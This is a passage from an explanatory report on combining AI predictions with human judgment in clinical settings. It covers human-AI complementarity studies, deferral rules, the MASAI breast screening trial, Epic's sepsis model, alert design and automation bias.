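| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in tasks of creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
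| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

So advice usually helped the person, but on average the combination did worse than the person or the model alone, whichever was better. The relevant comparison depends on which options are available. If the law rules out letting the model decide, it is the first row, which is encouraging.

The last two rows are the most useful for design. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with an experiment that used the same layout for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People spotting fake reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. In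 the hotel task, people who did little better than guessing had to decide when to overrule a much more accurate system.

Explaining the AI's suggestion and showing how confident the AI was, two popular remedies, made no significant difference on average. Only three experiments divided the work in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but the interval, from −0.42 to 0.87, is too wide to tell whether this helps or harms. Results also varied greatly between experiments, and many participants were students or online workers rather than professionals, so a hospital can't use −0.23 to predict the effect on its own staff.

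Donahue and colleagues show mathematically why complementarity is hard to get. In their model, there are different types of cases, and the person and the algorithm each have an average loss (a measure of how bad their errors are) on each type. When the person uses the algorithm, the average loss on each type falls between their separate losses. Here are two of their examples, with equal numbers of each type of patient. The last column shows the ideal, in which whichever of the two has the lower loss on a type decides those cases.

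| | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Doctor with algorithm | Better one decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, type 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Example 1, type 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Example 1, average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.425 |
| Example 2, type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Example 2, type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Example 2, average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.275 |

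In both examples, the doctor gives 75% of the weight to whichever judgment, their own or the algorithm's, is better for that type of patient. In the first example, the joint decision still doesn't beat the algorithm alone. It does in the second, but only because the doctor and the algorithm are good at very different things. Even there, patients of type 2 do worse with the joint decision (0.46) than with the doctor alone (0.35). Letting the better one decide beats the joint decision in both examples, provided that someone can tell which one is better.

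### Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to examine chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. The radiologists sometimes saw only the X-ray, and at other times also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and lab results), or both. The AI used only the X-ray. Most of the conditions they looked for have no definitive test, so the researchers counted an assessment as accurate if it agreed with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

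The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Giving the radiologists the clinical history, which the AI lacked, brought their estimates 4% closer on average to the specialists' verdict. Showing them the AI's predictions moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but didn't make them more accurate on average.

The average combined two opposite effects. The AI's predictions made the radiologists more accurate when they showed with high confidence that a condition was absent, but less accurate when they were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attributed the harm to two errors. First, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, 0.26 compared with 0.88 for their own, where 1 would mean counting it in full. This error alone can't explain the harm, because someone who gives good advice too little weight still benefits from it a little.

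The radiologists' second error was to treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although they and the AI were looking at the same image. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 40%, and the AI, based on the same shadow, also gives 40%. The AI's prediction adds no information, so the estimate should stay at 40%. Two independent pieces of evidence of this strength would justify 80%. With the weights the team estimated, the radiologist would end up at about 53%, and might order a follow-up that the shadow alone didn't justify.

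Agarwal and colleagues favour dividing cases between the AI and radiologists. When the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, seeing the prediction helped radiologists, but the AI alone did better. When the AI's prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, and did best without seeing its prediction. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they saw the AI's predictions. For most patients, the best choice was therefore the AI alone or a radiologist alone.

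The conclusion depends on radiologists continuing to make these errors. If they combined the two sources correctly, many more patients would be better off with a joint decision, so training might change the answer. The participants had seen only fifty practice cases with the AI's output, and doctors who use a tool for years may learn when to trust it. The effect also varied between radiologists, 48% of whom improved with the AI. Later work that Agarwal and colleagues cite found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicts who will improve (Yu and colleagues, 2024), but that radiologists with a more realistic view of their own accuracy gain more (Martin, 2026). The finding about unaided accuracy complicates the explanation by Vaccaro and colleagues, because at least among these professionals, being good at the task did not reliably lead to improvement with the AI.

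### A rule for dividing cases

To divide cases well, a designer has to compare costs. Let *C* be the cost of an error, *m* the chance that the model gets this case wrong, *h* the chance that the person gets it wrong, and *r* the cost of the person's time. If the model decides, the expected cost is *C* × *m*. If the person decides, it is *C* × *h* + *r*. So the model should decide when

*C* × *m* < *C* × *h* + *r*, which is the same as *m* − *h* < *r* / *C*.

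With an error cost of 100 and a review cost of 3:

| | Model's error | Person's error | Cost if the model decides | Cost if the person decides | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy case | 4% | 8% | 4 | 8 + 3 = 11 | Model |
| Hard case | 25% | 15% | 25 | 15 + 3 = 18 | Person |

The second form of the rule shows how much accuracy the person's time is worth. Here *r* / *C* is 3%, so the model should keep a case even if it is up to 3 percentage points more likely than the person to get it wrong. That margin shrinks if errors cost more or the person's time costs less. With an error cost of 1,000, it would be 0.3 points.

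Now suppose that 800 of 1,000 cases are easy and 200 are hard:

| | Errors | Cost of errors | Cost of time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 94 | 9,400 | 3,000 | 12,400 |
| Model alone | 82 | 8,200 | 0 | 8,200 |
| Divided | 62 | 6,200 | 600 | 6,800 |

Giving a person the model's advice on every case would cost 3,000 in time alone. To match the total cost of dividing the cases between the model and a person, the advised person could make only 38 errors, compared with 62 when the cases are divided. If advice made people that accurate on some kinds of case, the designer could add it as a third option and choose the cheapest for each case: the model alone, a person alone, or a person with advice. Agarwal and colleagues do this for X-rays, weighing the dollar value of missed diagnoses and false alarms against that of a radiologist's time.

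If a missed illness is worse than a false alarm, the two errors also need separate costs. *C* × *m* then becomes the model's chance of a miss times the cost of a miss, plus its chance of a false alarm times the cost of a false alarm. The person's term changes in the same way. Someone has to choose these costs, and a hospital that avoids stating one for a missed cancer still sets it implicitly when it decides how many people read each scan.

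### Estimating who is more likely to be wrong

The rule needs *m* and *h* for each new case before anyone knows the right answer. *Learned deferral* estimates them from past cases. The developers collect cases that have a known outcome, a prediction from the model and a decision that a person made without the model. They then train one predictor of the model's errors and another of the person's, and use them to send each new case to the model or the person, whichever has the lower expected cost. Some methods train the model and the deferral rule together, so that training focuses on the cases the model will decide.

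Many systems estimate only the model's error. *Careful Judge* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents CARE, a system that lets the model decide when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise asks a person. CARE learns from each answer, and on four datasets from areas such as driving and robotics, it needed 25% to 81% fewer human reviews than the comparison methods. But it treats the person's answer as always correct. In the deferral rule, that would mean setting *h* to zero, so every case with a model error above 3% would go to a person. That would include the easy case above, where the model's error is 4% and the person's is 8%.

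Even a system that estimates human error can fail if the estimate comes from conditions unlike those in which staff work. In the hard case above, the person should decide as long as their error rate is below 22%. Suppose the developers measured a rate of 15% in a study that gave experts the full clinical history and plenty of time. If busy staff without the history are wrong 30% of the time, the person's expected cost is 33 rather than 18, and the model should decide instead. The system would keep sending such cases to staff, and the model's accuracy figures would not reveal the problem.

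Deferral itself also changes the mix of cases that people review. Before launch, a radiologist sees mostly healthy patients. Afterwards, the model handles the easy cases, and most of what remains is difficult. This could tire radiologists, but it could also make them more alert. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* points out that only 1% to 20% of chest X-rays show a disease, and that spending most of the day on normal images may make radiologists more likely to miss the abnormal ones. Records from before launch can't show which effect is larger.

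A team can find out by also sending people a small random sample of the cases the model decides, mixed in with their usual work, and by recording what the model would have decided on the cases it left to them. Comparing both sets of decisions with the eventual outcomes gives up-to-date estimates of *m* and *h*. The team should make this comparison separately for each group of staff if there is enough data, since an average over Angelova's judges would have hidden the 10% who should have had the final say. In courts, the selective labels problem would remain.

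### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest randomised test of dividing work by risk score is the MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial, an AI system gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the system also marked suspicious areas on images scoring 8 or above.

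Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, reported the first full results, covering about 106,000 women randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard screening. Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the final results after two years of follow-up.

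| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Finding more cancers is not always good, because some would never have caused harm. The rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, is a better test because it includes cancers that screening missed. This rate was 12% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The team had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the trial shows that the AI-supported method was not much worse on this measure, but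 not that it was better. Sensitivity rose by a statistically significant amount, but mostly because screening found more cancers, some of which may have been harmless.

MASAI did not test the full deferral rule, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The AI decided only whether a second reading was worthwhile. Varying this makes sense because a second reading costs about the same for every woman but is more likely to catch a missed cancer when the risk is high. The radiologists also saw the AI's scores and marks, so the trial can't separate the effect of this advice from the effect of dividing the work. It does suggest that the disappointing result for advice in the X-ray experiment doesn't hold for every tool. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have started using AI-supported screening.

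Other ways of using the same kind of AI in screening give different results. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a British study, used the AI to trigger an additional reading, which found more cancers but increased the workload by 6%. The study also modelled two forms of triage. One cut the workload by 44% but missed one cancer that standard reading had found, while the other cut it by 37% and missed none. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review by Roy, Sossavi and Molière, concluded that triage consistently halves the workload without finding fewer cancers, but that replacing the second radiologist with an AI may only move the work to the people who settle disagreements.

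A screening programme could go further and let the AI clear low-risk mammograms without a radiologist. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* notes that over 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, so most of the reading time goes to healthy women. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* describes a test on past mammograms in which the AI cleared the normal ones and assisted radiologists with the rest. The combination had 89.8% sensitivity and 94.4% specificity, compared with 87.2% and 93.4% for the average radiologist and 84.6% and 91.3% for the AI alone. So an AI that was worse than the average radiologist overall could still improve the results by deciding only the cases it was good at. But a test on past mammograms can't show how radiologists would read once the AI had removed the easy cases.

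*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the literature from 2015 to 2025, concluded that the evidence supported AI as a second reader but not as a replacement for radiologists. It estimated that these systems had an average AUC of about 0.89, but that the AUC in a new programme could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. At the lower end, far more cancers would get low scores, so a programme should measure the AI's errors on its own patients before letting it clear anyone.

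## Matching alerts to staff time and to an action they can take

Unless a model decides a case alone, its score creates work for someone. A nurse who receives a sepsis alert has to open the record, see the patient, and perhaps take blood and find a doctor. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It is a leading cause of death in hospital, and early antibiotics save lives. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) found that most published reports of prediction models in hospital use were about sepsis, which means that much of what researchers know about alerts comes from that condition.

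### From a threshold to a workload

Positive predictive value (PPV) depends on the model's accuracy and on prevalence, the share of all patients who have the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose 70 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and a model has a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. It correctly flags 23 of the 70 and misses 47. It also flags 17% of the 930 patients without sepsis, which is 158 patients. That makes 181 alerts, of which 23, or 13%, are true. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, staff spend about 30 hours to find 23 patients with sepsis.

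A better model, with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, raises 149 alerts, of which 56 are true. But if staff have time to answer only 60, and answer them in no particular order, they reach about 23 patients with sepsis, no more than they would have found with the worse model and time to answer every alert.

Staff could start with the highest scores, or the hospital could raise the threshold. At a higher threshold the better model might have 53% sensitivity and 98% specificity:

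| | Worse model | Better model | Better model, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 181 | 149 | 56 |
| True alerts | 23 | 56 | 37 |
| Cases reached with time for 60 alerts | 8 | 23 | 37 |

The higher threshold lowers the model's sensitivity, yet staff reach 14 more patients, because the limit was their time.

False alerts also affect how people treat the true ones. Lee, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems*, define *alert fatigue* as an inadequate response to alerts because of their frequency and burden. A nurse who has checked seven patients in a row and found nothing may reasonably be slower to check the eighth. The 60 in the example may therefore shrink as alerts increase.

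### The Epic sepsis model

The worse model's figures are close to those of Epic's first sepsis model, which was released in 2018 and installed in hundreds of American hospitals. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63. Epic's documentation had given a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At a threshold within Epic's suggested range, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays and missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

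The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but clinicians had treated 660 of them promptly. An alert might have improved care only for the other 183, who had not received antibiotics in time, and only if it came early enough. Alerts appeared in 6,971 stays, or about 38 stays for each patient an alert might have helped.

Part of the disagreement with Epic was over how to define sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful.

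Timing matters at least as much. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection* summarises a later study of Epic's model. The model's AUC was 0.87 when the study included predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 with only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, with only those made before the first signs of treatment. Much of the model's apparent accuracy therefore came from predictions made after clinicians had begun to act.

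*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem in two county emergency departments in Houston. The model raised a pop-up alert in 7,183 of 145,885 visits, and sepsis followed within six hours in 550 of those 7,183, a positive predictive value of 7.6%. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had started. The alerts may have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics used to define sepsis, which would have made the model look better than it was.

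*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) also found that Epic's prediction tools generally performed worse in outside tests than the company had reported, and that results varied a great deal between sites. TechTarget gives an average AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common.

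Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems that had each retrained it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version performed better than the first version at every site and threshold. The 2021 results therefore don't describe Epic's current product, although Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

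The number of alerts remains a problem. To catch 60% of cases, the four health systems needed thresholds from 14 to 37 on the model's 100-point scale, and only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more alerts than it expected, or miss many more cases. The model also needs a blood count to make a reliable prediction in the first hour. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour but had no blood count, so they had no usable score in time.

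The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so the number of alerts per case depends on how soon sepsis must follow for an alert to count as correct:

| Sepsis must follow within | Alerts per true alert, across the four systems |
|---|---|
| 4 hours | 24 to 69 |
| 12 hours | 21 to 35 |
| The rest of the stay | 4 to 8 |

The relevant row depends on what staff do in response to an alert. If a nurse goes to the bedside immediately, it is the first row. The last row is more relevant if staff only add the patient to a watchlist, which takes less effort and is still useful if sepsis develops two days later.

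Hospitals often mute repeated alerts about the same patient. Wong, Currey and colleagues estimated that muting alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce their number, although most of the rest would still be false. But Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that muting lowered the AUC for individual predictions from 0.62 to 0.53 in records from three hospitals near Boston. Muting can also leave staff with almost no warning, for example if a false alert two hours after a patient arrives mutes further alerts until the tenth hour and the patient develops sepsis in the eleventh. This preprint used the version of the model that Epic ships, without local retraining, so muting may lower the AUC less at other hospitals.

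### Choosing a threshold

A common way to choose a threshold is to balance sensitivity against specificity. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tried this and other methods on the second version of Epic's sepsis model. They ran the model at Mass General Brigham, a Boston-based group of nine hospitals, without showing clinicians the scores. Balancing the two measures gave a threshold of 9. At that threshold, the model flagged 82% of sepsis cases, and 11% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It flagged about 42,000 patients over the 168-day study, or 28 per hospital per day.

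No one had asked whether the hospitals could check 28 patients a day. The method also makes an implicit judgement about how many false alerts are acceptable to catch one more case, because it gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a point of specificity. There were 5,832 sepsis cases among 198,494 encounters, so a point of sensitivity was 58 patients with sepsis and a point of specificity was 1,927 patients without it. Equal weighting therefore means accepting 33 false alerts for each additional case caught. That may be right, but clinicians should make the choice deliberately.

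*Net benefit* makes this choice explicit. Let *p* be the lowest risk at which a check is worthwhile. At exactly that risk, the expected gain from finding a case equals the expected cost of checking someone who doesn't have the condition:

*p* × gain = (1 − *p*) × cost

One false alert therefore costs *p* / (1 − *p*) as much as one true alert gains. Subtracting the false alerts at that rate gives

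Net benefit = true alerts / *N* − (false alerts / *N*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

where *N* is the number of patients. If staff think it worth checking ten patients to find one case, *p* is 10% and nine false alerts cancel out one true one. For the models above, per 1,000 patients:

| Lowest risk worth a check | False alerts that cancel a true one | Worse model | Better model | Better model, higher threshold | Check everyone |
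|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 15 | 51 | 36 | 21 |
| 10% | 9 | 5 | 46 | 35 | −33 |
| 25% | 3 | −30 | 25 | 31 | −240 |

Checking no one scores zero. In the first row, the worse model is less useful than checking everyone, and in the last row it is more harmful than having no model. The better model should have the lower threshold if checks take little staff time and the higher one if they take a lot.

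A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of values of *p*. Dutta and colleagues plotted one for each of three official definitions of sepsis and found that the model had less net benefit under one definition than under the other two. A hospital therefore has to decide what it wants to detect before it chooses a threshold.

Net benefit is normally calculated as if staff answer every alert. If they have time for only 60, the better model's net benefit at *p* = 10% drops from 46 to under 20 at the lower threshold but stays at 35 at the higher one, so the higher threshold becomes the better choice.

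Staff may have enough time in total to answer alerts, but not when the alerts come. In the hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, 13.6% of predictions in the first two hours after admission reached the alert threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later on. Suppose a team can answer 10 alerts an hour and 60 arrive over six hours, with 25 in the first hour, 15 in the second, and 5 in each of the remaining four. The team can answer all 60 within the six hours, but by the end of the second hour 20 alerts are waiting, and the team will take two hours to get to the last of them. The median warning before sepsis in Tuttle's data was also two hours, so that delay would use up all of the warning for a typical patient.

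Before launch, a hospital can use a simulation to test whether staff will have time to act on the alerts. It replays a few months of past records, raises an alert whenever a score crosses the threshold, and puts the alerts in a queue. Simulated staff take them one at a time, with realistic times per check and fewer people on at night. The hospital then counts how many patients with sepsis the staff would have reached before treatment began, and repeats the exercise with other thresholds, muting periods and staffing levels. The accuracy of the result depends on the assumed times, so someone should time real checks first. The simulation cannot show whether staff will start ignoring alerts.

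### Systems with a response built in

Amusa and colleagues describe two very different approaches tried at Duke University's hospitals. One used the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs, to trigger pop-ups for ward nurses. It produced 175,357 alerts, sometimes over 100 a day for a single patient, and the nurses ignored 86% of them. The team found no clear effect on the combined rate of death and transfer to intensive care. At the academic hospital, the adjusted hazard ratio (the rate of these events with the alerts divided by the rate without them) was 0.94, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 1.05.

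The other approach was Sepsis Watch, which Duke launched in its emergency department in November 2018. A deep-learning model updates each patient's risk score every five minutes. Rapid-response nurses, whose job includes helping patients who are getting worse, monitor these scores on a dashboard that clinicians helped design. After the launch, Duke doubled its rate of completing the tests and treatments that American hospitals are supposed to give within three hours of sepsis.

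The comparison favours Sepsis Watch, but the two systems also used different models in different parts of the hospital, so it cannot isolate the effect of any one difference. A before-and-after result can also reflect other changes at the same time, such as training or extra attention to sepsis. Reports of high engagement among the nurses came from interviews, without usage figures.

Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, have since tested the Sepsis Watch model in the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. Wong, Currey and colleagues cite this study among those of models with generally higher reported AUCs than Epic's second version. The study tested only the model, but Duke also assigned nurses to watch the dashboard, so a hospital that installs the model without doing the same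 has not reproduced Duke's program.

TREWS (the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System) asks a clinician to evaluate each alert and confirm or dismiss it. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied it in five hospitals, where it monitored 590,736 patients. They analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alerts came before antibiotics. After adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did, a relative reduction of 18.7%. Among patients whom the system also flagged as high-risk, the difference was 4.5 points (Medical Xpress, 2022).

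The study could not show that the alert caused this difference, because no one randomised how quickly clinicians responded (Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues, 2026, *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*). For example, patients whose alerts went unanswered for longer may have had a smaller or overstretched care team, which could have made them more likely to die with or without an alert (Freethink, *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*). The study also compared quick responses with slow ones among patients who all had an alert, so it didn't measure the effect of installing the system. Several of its authors had financial ties to Bayesian Health, which markets TREWS. Still, the result is a good reason to measure response times.

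Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, uses its Advance Alert Monitor to estimate the risk that a ward patient will deteriorate in the next 12 hours. Alerts go to specially trained nurses working remotely, who review the record and phone a rapid-response nurse at the hospital if the patient seems to need attention. This spares ward staff most of the false alerts, but Kaiser has to pay the remote nurses to review them.

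*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) studied the programme as it spread through 19 hospitals. It compared patients who triggered an alert with patients who would have triggered one at hospitals that didn't yet have the system. The first group's risk of dying within 30 days was 0.84 times that of the second (95% interval 0.78 to 0.90). This comparison is stronger than the one for TREWS because it doesn't depend on how quickly individual staff responded. But the hospitals did not start in a random order, so other improvements over the same period could explain part of the difference. The study also tested the model, the remote nurses and the bedside response only together.

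Randomised trials deal with these problems better, though few exist. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, in which an early warning flag came with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. In another trial, at a Thai hospital, alerts cut the median time to antibiotics only from 50 minutes to 46, perhaps because treatment was already fast. The first trial can't separate the effect of the flag from that of the pharmacist, but a hospital could adopt both.

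Larger trials have had mixed results. Amusa and colleagues list a preprint of the CONCERN trial, which randomised groups of ward patients and reported 35.6% lower mortality with an early warning system. They also list a stepped-wedge trial, in which sites switch to a new system one after another. In that trial, a digital early warning score changed neither deaths nor admissions to intensive care. Building in a response seems to help but doesn't guarantee a benefit.

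### Eye screening in Thailand

Models create work besides alerts. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that were using a Google system to screen people with diabetes. The system checked for retinopathy, which is damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Before the clinics had the system, nurses photographed patients' eyes, sent the pictures to a specialist and sometimes waited weeks for a result. The system could give a result during the visit.

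To stay accurate, the system rejected photographs that were too blurred or dark. In the first six months, it rejected 393 of 1,838 images (21%). Many clinics had no room they could darken properly, and nurses had little time to retake pictures. Nurses were especially frustrated when the system rejected an image they could read themselves. The system also needed to upload each image, so patients waited when the internet was slow. At one clinic, a two-hour outage cut the number of people screened in a day from 200 to 100.

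Under the study's rules, a patient with an unreadable image had to see a specialist at another hospital. For some this meant a long journey and a day off work, even though nobody had found anything wrong with their eyes. Some nurses therefore discouraged patients from taking part. The researchers later changed the rules so that a specialist would review these images and decide whether the patient needed to travel.

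Fieldwork of this kind can show who ends up doing the work, which a laboratory test would have missed, but not whether the system prevented blindness or how common these problems would be elsewhere. A stricter image standard made the system's answers more accurate, but left the cases it didn't answer to nurses, patients and specialists. TRICORDER's plan had a similar weak point in its slow referral pathway.

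### Ways of delivering a score

Amusa and colleagues distinguish five ways to deliver a score, which hospitals can combine:

| Method | Who receives it | When | What they can do next | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up alert | Whoever has the record open | While they are doing something else | Accept or dismiss it | They dismiss it out of habit |
| Passive display | Anyone who looks at the screen | Whenever they look | Decide for themselves what to do | No one looks |
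| Worklist | A person with time set aside, such as a pharmacist | At a regular point in the shift | Work down from the highest risk | The list is longer than the time available |
| Linked orders | Someone who can order treatment | When the alert appears | Order tests and drugs in one step | They treat a false alarm |
| Team message | A named team | Immediately | Meet at the bedside | Each false alert interrupts several people |

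Interruptive alerts, such as pop-ups, can cause alert fatigue, while passive displays may get little use. Lee and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of models in clinical use up to 2019. Alert fatigue came up in 11 of the 18 studies with interruptive alerts, but in only 3 of the 22 with passive displays. One team blamed its passive display for low use. These counts include only what authors chose to mention, so the true rates could be quite different.

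A pop-up can also come later than its designer expects. In Houston, the alert appeared only when a clinician opened the patient's record. If a patient's score crossed the threshold at two o'clock and no clinician opened the record until four, the alert was delayed by two hours. A message or a monitored dashboard could have reached someone sooner.

An interruption makes more sense when it leads directly to a decision that can't wait. COMPOSER, a deep-learning sepsis model at the University of California, San Diego, sends each nurse only about 1.65 pop-ups a month. Amusa and colleagues report that nurses acknowledged nearly all of them promptly. The death rate among patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after the launch, though this was another before-and-after comparison. In *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025),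 a pop-up prompted staff to call a "sepsis huddle", a short meeting about whether the child needed treatment.

Linked orders and team messages reduce the delay between seeing an alert and acting on it. In one surgical intensive care unit, an alert let nurses page the resident doctor, the pharmacist and the charge nurse together, and the average time to antibiotics fell from 4.2 hours to 1.6. The study was small and had no concurrent control group. Acting faster can also do harm when most alerts are false, because unnecessary antibiotics can cause side effects and resistance. A linked order for a blood test is therefore safer than one for a drug. Azamfirei and colleagues argue that an alert should prompt a reassessment rather than trigger antibiotics automatically.

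Worklists suit decisions that can wait a few hours, such as planning a discharge, but staff still need the capacity to act on them. At Duke, staff discussed patients from a readmission-risk worklist with case managers, but could offer help for only about a quarter of the flagged discharges. The staff who will use the list should say how many patients they can help in a shift, and the list should include no more than that number.

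### Signs that the alerts are failing

The first sign to look for is staff closing alerts without reading them. Amusa and colleagues cite override rates of 49% to 96% in studies other than Duke's. A high rate alone proves little, because if 13% of alerts are true, a nurse who judged every alert correctly would dismiss the other 87%. Comparing the dismissal rates for alerts that turned out to be true and those that turned out to be false is more informative. If the rates are about the same, staff are not using the alerts to tell patients apart. Dismissals within a second or two suggest the same thing.

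Alerts may also arrive after treatment has begun. A hospital can check this by comparing the time of each alert with the time of the first order for antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test, which doctors use to assess sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The hospital should report the share of true alerts that came before the first of these orders, as well as the median warning time, because the median can be several hours even when many alerts came too late.

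An alert that no one is responsible for is the hardest failure to see in the logs. If a warning appears to everyone who opens a record, the doctor and nurse may each assume the other is dealing with it. The log then shows that several people saw the alert, even though no one examined the patient. Every alert should have a named role responsible for it on every shift, a time limit for responding, and a second person who gets it if the first doesn't answer. Someone should also be responsible for the alert threshold. Amusa and colleagues report that sepsis alerts rose by 43% in one deployment during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that the hospital temporarily turned the model off.

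## Anticipating how professionals respond to a score

A nurse with time to answer every alert still has to decide how much weight to give the score. Some people follow a score, some ignore it, and some start weighing the whole decision differently. A design that suits one response can make another worse. For instance, a reminder that the model makes mistakes may help staff who trust it too much, but give staff who already ignore it another reason to.

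Research on courts and child protection describes five main responses:

- *Automation bias* is following a system's advice despite available information that it is wrong. A caseworker might close a case of real abuse because the score was low (an *omission error*), or send an investigator to a safe family because the score was high (a *commission error*).
- *Algorithm aversion* is ignoring a system's advice after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than the person.
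- *Attention to extremes* is acting on very high or very low scores and disregarding the rest.
- *Justified override* is departing from the score because of something the model doesn't know, like Meehl's broken leg.
- *A shift in aims* happens when seeing a score changes how much the person cares about risk compared with other goals, such as keeping a family together.

Automation bias leads people to accept wrong advice (*over-reliance*), and algorithm aversion leads them to reject correct advice (*under-reliance*). *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews earlier research on when each is likely. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in tasks where a person could in principle check the answer, such as diagnosing a fault in a cockpit, and aversion in predictions about the future, where any method will sometimes be wrong. Time pressure and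 complex tasks increase over-reliance, while having to answer publicly for a decision reduces it. Risk scores in courts and child protection are predictions about the future, but staff often use them under time pressure, so it is hard to predict which problem a new tool will have.

### Why the override rate is not enough

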